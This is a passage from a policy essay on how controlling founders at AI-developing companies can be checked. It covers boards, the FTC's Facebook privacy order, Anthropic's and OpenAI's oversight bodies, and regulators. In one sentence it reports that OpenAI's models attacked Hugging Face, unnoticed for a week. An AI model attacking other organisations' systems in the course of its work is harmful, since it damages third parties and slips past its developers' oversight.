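Average returns may also not reflect the risk of rare disasters. Suppose each of Ritter's 309 dual-class technology companies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There would be about a 40% chance that none of them caused one in three years, and their average return would then look as good as if they were all safe. A study comparing product recalls, safety fines or AI incidents at founder-controlled and other companies would be more useful.

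### Founders, successors and heirs

Founder control widens the range of decisions a company can make. Shareholder pressure can stop a chief executive from being unusually cautious or unusually reckless, but a founder with secure voting control is free to be either.

Whether the wider range reduces risk depends on how far a cautious founder can lower the risk and how far a reckless one can raise it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a major release carries a 2% risk of disaster at a company with dispersed shareholders, 0% under a cautious founder and 10% under a reckless one. Founder control then lowers the average risk only if more than four in five founders are cautious. If shareholders push so hard for speed that the ordinary company's risk is 8%, only slightly more than one founder in five needs to be cautious. The case for founder control is therefore strongest where shareholders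 are most impatient. Investors in Meta and Alphabet probably have less reason to be impatient than investors in a company running out of money, because both companies make large profits.

The range of possible decisions depends on Zuckerberg at Meta and on Musk at SpaceX. Zuckerberg told an audience in 2025 that he basically doesn't believe in delegation, so he is less likely to leave important releases to subordinates whom directors could safely overrule. Alphabet's range is narrower because Page and Brin usually have to agree to replace directors, which limits what one reckless founder could do. This protection is weaker if they hold similar views, and Page wrote in the 2004 letter that he, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, "generally think alike".

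Someone other than today's founders may also make the most dangerous decisions. Page and Brin are in their early fifties, and control could last for decades or pass to someone else. SpaceX's charter lets certain relatives and trusts receive new ten-vote shares. Shari Redstone inherited her controlling position at CBS. An heir might be more careful than the founder, but investors who trusted Page and Brin in 2004 had no chance to judge their successors. Anthropic's special share avoids this problem because it disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds it.

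Even where the argument succeeds, it justifies protecting founders from impatient shareholders but not from careful directors. A founder could still delay a model if the board had the power to stop releases but not to order them. Such a board might sometimes block a safe model, which would cost the company money and could help a less careful rival. But a founder who wants control in order to be cautious has little reason to object to directors having the power to be more cautious.

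## Arrangements that a controlling founder cannot undo alone

A founder who gave directors the power to stop releases could take it back by replacing them, unless replacing them required someone else's consent. How well an arrangement binds a founder depends on who can undo it, how quickly, who would find out, and who can enforce it.

### Two attempts that failed

xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023. Directors of a benefit corporation must consider the public good as well as profit. xAI's stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada also required an outsider to assess the company's performance every year, and required xAI to publish a report.

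xAI dropped the status in May 2024 without announcing it, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts from state records. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a benefit corporation. So did Musk's own lawyer, in a court filing against OpenAI that same month, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion. The summary adds that xAI never published an impact report.

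Musk controlled xAI, so nobody else could stop him from dropping its benefit-corporation status, and the public took more than a year to notice. Outsiders could have done little even if they had known at once, because benefit-corporation laws generally let only shareholders and directors sue. Keeping the status would have given xAI's directors a firmer legal basis for putting safety ahead of profit, but Musk could still have replaced them.

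DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, spent years trying to get a legal structure of its own. Its founders wanted one like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had refused and that DeepMind's leaders had told staff so in April. Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the lab, but it never published the members' names.

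DeepMind's founders were asking Google to give up control it had already paid for. Before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement, they had far more bargaining power and could have insisted on a written, legally enforceable right to independence.

### The FTC's order on Facebook

The strongest outside constraint on a founder's power over directors at any of the three companies is a privacy order. Facebook accepted it in July 2019, as part of the $5 billion settlement over its broken 2012 privacy agreement with the FTC. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) sets out the terms, which the FTC formally adopted in April 2020 after a court approved them. The main rules on the board are:

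- Facebook must have a privacy committee made up of independent directors who understand privacy and compliance. It must meet at least four times a year, and management must brief it every quarter.
- A nominating committee, also made up of independent directors, has the sole authority to recommend candidates for the board. It also recommends who joins or leaves the privacy committee, and the board cannot make either change without its recommendation.
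- Shareholders need two-thirds of all votes to remove a privacy committee member from the board for doing the committee's work in good faith. They need the same two-thirds if they give a different reason in order to get round the rule.
- An outside assessor reviews the privacy programme and meets the committee every quarter without management. The company can't appoint or remove the assessor unless a majority of the committee agrees.

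Facebook had to put the two-thirds rule in its charter and is not allowed to change it while the order lasts. Delaware's code lets a charter require more than a simple majority, so the rule is legally more secure than the Nutrisystem bylaw that a court struck down. The order lasts until 2040, or longer if the government sues over a new violation and doesn't lose.

Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, 5.7 percentage points short of two-thirds, so he can't dismiss these directors alone, though he can dismiss Meta's other directors that way. He would need only about 15% of the votes he doesn't hold.

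The protection has two gaps. The two-thirds rule covers removal but not the annual election, so Zuckerberg could wait and then elect someone else. Members of the nominating committee also have no protection unless they sit on the privacy committee too. He could replace them, and the new members could recommend moving a troublesome director off the privacy committee, which would end that director's protection under the two-thirds rule. The FTC could argue in court that this evaded the order, but the directors would already be gone.

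Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) argues that the privacy committee had little independence because Zuckerberg's votes decided who sat on the nominating committee. Chopra thought the two-thirds rule would rarely matter, since shareholders seldom remove directors between elections and the committee could do too little to give anyone a reason to remove its members. It could not veto management decisions, and its members owed their legal duty to shareholders rather than users.

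Chopra also objected that the order required Facebook to document privacy risks but not to limit them. He compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wanted to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* reports that she also complained that the public would learn too little about the company's compliance.

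The FTC's order left privacy decisions with Zuckerberg, but it took away his power to dismiss a few directors by himself and gave those directors reliable information. The FTC's majority overstated the order's effect when it presented the order as an end to his unfettered control over privacy decisions.

Public information about the committee since then supports Chopra's view of its powers, though the committee has done some of what the FTC wanted. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) let the committee reject management's choice of assessor or privacy compliance officer, and only a majority of the committee could remove either. The committee could also investigate anything within its remit, with full access to the company's records and staff.

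The committee's 2024 charter also covered AI, but in much less detail. For privacy, where the FTC dictated the terms, it required quarterly briefings, private meetings with the assessor and a review of management's plans to fix problems. AI came under "product compliance", where the main instruction was a single line requiring the committee to provide oversight. So when Meta's staff were arguing about chatbots for teenagers, the directors had almost no set procedure for hearing about AI risks, though they had a detailed one for privacy.

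The order allows an existing committee to take on this work, and Meta's Audit & Privacy Committee has done it since 2025. The two-thirds rule protects Peggy Alford because she sits on that committee, but as chair of the nominating committee she also helps decide who serves alongside her.

The assessor seems to have been more than a formality. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order, citing gaps in the privacy programme that the assessor had found. It also proposed stricter limits. Meta disputed the accusation and fought the proposal in court. The public can't tell whether the committee had pressed Meta to close those gaps, because the committee's minutes are private.

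### The same design for a safety committee

A regulator could require an AI safety committee modeled on the privacy committee, with expert members, a protected assessor and a two-thirds rule in the charter. It would also need at least the power to refuse consent to a release, which the privacy committee lacks.

Without that power, directors with secure seats may still give way. When Zuckerberg wanted non-voting shares in 2016, a committee of three directors negotiated with him on behalf of the other shareholders. One of them, Susan Desmond-Hellmann, testified that the committee believed it had "no real ability to say 'no'" to him, according to the shareholders' complaint quoted by Sale (2023) in *Monitoring Facebook*. Sale adds that directors who had tried to restrain Zuckerberg arguably left the board in 2019 and 2020, around the time the FTC order took shape.

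Suppose Meta had a three-member safety committee with the power to block a release, and it blocked one. Zuckerberg could not remove its members for that decision without other shareholders' votes. But he could replace most of the other nine directors, and the new majority could dissolve the committee or take the decision back. To prevent this, the charter would have to give the power directly to the committee and forbid the board from dissolving it or changing its members during a dispute. Zuckerberg and a friendly board could still amend the charter, so someone outside the company would need the right to block the amendment. The FTC holds that right in the privacy order.

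A two-thirds rule would protect directors fairly well at Alphabet, where Page and Brin would need about 30% of the other votes, twice the proportion Zuckerberg would need at Meta. It would do nothing at SpaceX, because Musk has 82.3% of the votes. Requiring a majority of the votes that the controller does not hold would work at all three companies.

The assessor would need a standard to apply. Chopra pointed out that the FTC gave the privacy assessor no benchmark for an effective programme, and that PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook under the 2012 agreement while the violations continued. An AI assessor who only had to confirm that Meta followed its own framework could approve a dangerous model if the paperwork was complete. The assessor would do more good by reporting whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion that the model is safe, and telling the committee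 directly if it doesn't.

A quarterly schedule also suits release decisions less well than privacy oversight. Privacy problems usually build up over months, so a quarterly meeting can catch them, but a model may go from final tests to release in days. The committee would need the test results before the release date rather than at its next scheduled meeting.

### Directors whom someone else chooses

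Under the FTC order, Zuckerberg still elects Meta's directors. OpenAI and Anthropic each give that choice to a body that no founder's votes control. Bebchuk and Hamdani propose another arrangement, in which a company's outside shareholders elect some of the directors.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust (2023 design) | Directors elected by outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can undo it? | The Foundation, after notifying two attorneys general | The trustees together with the board or the shareholders, or a large supermajority of shareholders without the trustees | Depends on the charter; safest if outside shareholders must consent |
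| How fast? | After 21 days' notice | As fast as the parties can agree or vote | As fast as the shareholders can vote |
| Who would know? | The attorneys general, before it happens | Those whose consent it needs | Shareholders |
| Who can enforce it? | The attorneys general | The company, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders | Outside shareholders, in court |

The OpenAI Foundation owns a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. OpenAI accepted these terms in 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which contain 20 concessions in all. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups, has tracked how OpenAI is carrying out the concessions.

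To protect the Foundation's power, the agreements also require OpenAI to get its written approval before creating new shares that vote on directors or changing the company's charter to the Foundation's disadvantage. Unlike Meta's directors, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety.

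The Foundation's main weakness is that it is hardly separate from the company. The two boards have had nearly the same members, and Bret Taylor chairs both. If the Foundation's board voted on whether to dismiss the company's directors for approving an unsafe model, most of its members would be voting on their own removal.

The agreements required OpenAI to have a second director, in addition to Zico Kolter, who served only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. Paul Christiano, who joined in September, appears to fill that seat, since the OpenAI Foundation says he will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Two directors can raise concerns, but the other directors can outvote them.

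Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety, but the contract is secret, so outsiders can't tell what the right covers. The attorneys general can ask to see it, which is some reassurance. OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public, and the coalition wants it to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers afterward.

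Anthropic's arrangement separates the people involved more clearly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of shares that elects and removes some of the directors. In 2023 the trustees could choose only a minority of the board, but *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that this number would grow. Since the company's listing in November 2026, they have elected most of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they have backgrounds in areas such as AI safety and national security, and the trust is designed to keep them from having a financial interest in the company.

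If the board stopped a release, Anthropic's co-founders could not use their special share to elect a new majority. The trust therefore gives the board the independence from the founders that a two-thirds rule is only meant to provide, because the directors don't depend on the founders for their seats.

The founders' votes could still help to change the trust itself. The 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders do that without the trustees' consent. If this route survived the listing, the special share counts towards the supermajority, and the threshold is 75%, then the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, would need about half of the rest. They couldn't undo the trust alone, but they would need far less outside help than anyone else.

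Trustees can also be too passive. They depend on Anthropic for most of what they know about its models, and if they chose weak directors, no one outside the trust could easily replace them. The power to choose directors removes one threat to a cautious board, but it doesn't make the board well informed or popular with employees, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

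Letting outside shareholders elect some directors would be a smaller change. Other countries have similar rules; Italian law, for instance, reserves at least one seat on a listed company's board for a candidate from minority shareholders. One such director at Meta could demand documents, record an objection and resign in public, but could not stop a release. Three of them could stop one if they made up a safety committee with the power to refuse consent, and Zuckerberg would have no vote on whether they stayed. They might not want to use that power, though, since few outside shareholders have supported proposals on AI oversight.

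### Special votes that expire

A company's charter can also set a date on which ten-vote shares become ordinary ones. Groupon, the discount website, ended its founders' special votes this way in 2016, five years after it went public. Bebchuk and Kastiel have suggested a fixed term that shareholders unconnected to the controller could vote to extend, so that a founder who was still doing well could keep control.

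The effect would differ a good deal between the three companies. The table gives estimates for one vote per share, based on current holdings.

| Controller | Votes now | Votes with one per share |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg at Meta | 61% | 14% |
| Page and Brin at Alphabet | 52.7% | 11% |
| Musk at SpaceX | 82.3% | 46% |

At Meta and Alphabet, the founders would remain influential, but other shareholders could outvote them. Musk would still hold close to a majority of the votes, and probably a majority of those cast at an ordinary meeting, since some shareholders don't vote. SpaceX would also have to give up the charter clauses that protect Musk's job and let Class B holders choose most of the board.

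Time limits on founder control are too slow to affect the next few generations of AI models. If Alphabet had adopted the seven-year limit that shareholders proposed in 2026, Page and Brin would have kept control until 2033. A founder whose control was about to end might also rush a favourite project. The main benefit of a limit is long-term, because it prevents one person's judgement from going unchecked for 40 years.

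Some charters end special votes when the founder leaves or dies. This would stop an heir from taking over, but it does nothing while the founder is in charge, and it gives the founder a reason to stay. Facebook's 2016 plan to issue non-voting shares would have converted Zuckerberg's special shares if he left the company's leadership, but Facebook dropped the plan, including this clause.

A controller with enough votes can also repeal a time limit before it takes effect, unless the charter requires the separate consent of shareholders whose shares carry one vote each.

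### Why a controller would agree

Founders can block almost all of these changes, so they will accept them only in return for something or to avoid something worse. Facebook accepted the privacy committee in a settlement that also released its officers and directors from claims of violating the 2012 agreement. Chopra objected strongly to that release because the FTC had not questioned Zuckerberg under oath. The shareholder suit over that deal brought further governance changes, though the directors denied that they had breached their duties by approving the deal, according to Meta's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee also resulted from a lawsuit.

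OpenAI made its concessions because it wanted to restructure and the two attorneys general could have opposed the restructuring. Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet have no charity in their corporate structures, so they don't need that kind of permission. They may still need a regulator's approval for a merger, and the regulator could ask for a protected safety committee as a condition if the law allowed it to consider safety.

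Investors and staff have more bargaining power before they commit than afterwards, as DeepMind's founders discovered. An investor whose money SpaceX needed could insist on a safety committee whose members Musk couldn't remove alone. A group of leading researchers could make the same demand before joining Meta. Both would have to get the promise into the charter or a contract they could enforce, because a founder can drop a company policy as quietly as xAI dropped its status as a benefit corporation.

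A founder might also accept such an arrangement voluntarily, because a promise is worth more to customers, governments and recruits if the founder can't break it. A founder who expects to stay careful gives up little by making that promise and gains some protection against a future lapse in judgement.

### Checks that don't depend on the board

Legal duties on the company don't need the founder's agreement, and replacing the directors doesn't remove them.

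California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the FTC's order gives Meta 30 days to report certain misuses of the data of 500 or more users. Such reports can stop a company from hiding a failure and may prevent the next one, but they cannot prevent the first. They also depend on the company noticing the failure. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

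A compulsory audit can find problems earlier, stop a company from claiming tests or safeguards that don't exist, and give regulators evidence that they could not collect themselves. But an auditor usually can't stop a release, and one who visits every two years will miss many models. If the founder's managers can choose and dismiss the auditor, the auditor also has much the same reason to be agreeable as a director does.

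Sale suggests going further and placing outside monitors at Facebook, using the system Fox News adopted after its own scandal as a starting point. She argues that the company has shown it won't limit itself. Monitors would see more than an occasional auditor and could question decisions before they were final. But unless a court or regulator acted on what they found, Zuckerberg could listen to their objections and proceed anyway.

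Fines for breaking a published framework make some careless releases more expensive, but the maximum fine under SB 53 is trivial for companies of this size. The law's protection for employees who report dangers may matter more, because it gives regulators a source of information that the founder doesn't control.

Only a regulator with the power to halt a model can overrule a controlling founder in the way a board's right to stop releases is supposed to. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk can dismiss the officials who make that decision. But the Commission needs evidence of a serious risk before it acts, and it may not have any until the model is in use. Its order also applies only in Europe, so a founder could still release the model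 everywhere else.
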